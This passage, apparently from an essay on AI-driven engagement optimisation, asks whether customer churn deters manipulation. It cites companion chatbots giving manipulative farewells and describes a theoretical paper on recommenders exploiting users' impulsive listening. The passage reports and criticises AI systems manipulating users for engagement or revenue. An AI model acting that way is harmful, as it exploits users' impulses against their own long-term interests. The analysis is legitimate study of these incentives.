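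A company might argue that it needs no special remedy, because customers who feel manipulated leave, and a system rewarded for long-run satisfaction will learn not to manipulate them. There is some evidence for this. In the earlier numerical case, counting future visits made the calm article the better choice again. People who received manipulative farewells from companion chatbots became more inclined to stop using the app, and shoppers misled in the mock shop regretted their purchases much more often. If harm soon leads to returns or cancellations, a company that tracks them has a commercial reason to avoid the harm.

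The argument is weaker when customers don't leave. Dependent users may return more often, and Bob would renew his subscription. If manipulation drives away 2% of users but raises spending by 3% among the rest, revenue rises by about 1%.

It also assumes that people act on their long-term interests. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide deliberately whether to open something but impulsively how long to stay. In one of the paper's examples, a listener wants calm music while working but gets absorbed in a favourite singer. If she listens to the singer for 10 minutes at a time and to calm music for 4, a service that maximises listening time will suggest the singer unless she accepts those suggestions less than 4/10 = 40% of the time.

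With every refusal, she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better suggestions later. Shirali proves that only users who look far enough ahead find this worthwhile, while the others end up furthering the service's objective. Users may have to look a long way ahead, but less so if they can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click. The model is purely theoretical. A news app could offer such a signal as a "fewer stories like this" button beside each article, though it would help only readers who had noticed that the stories unsettled them.
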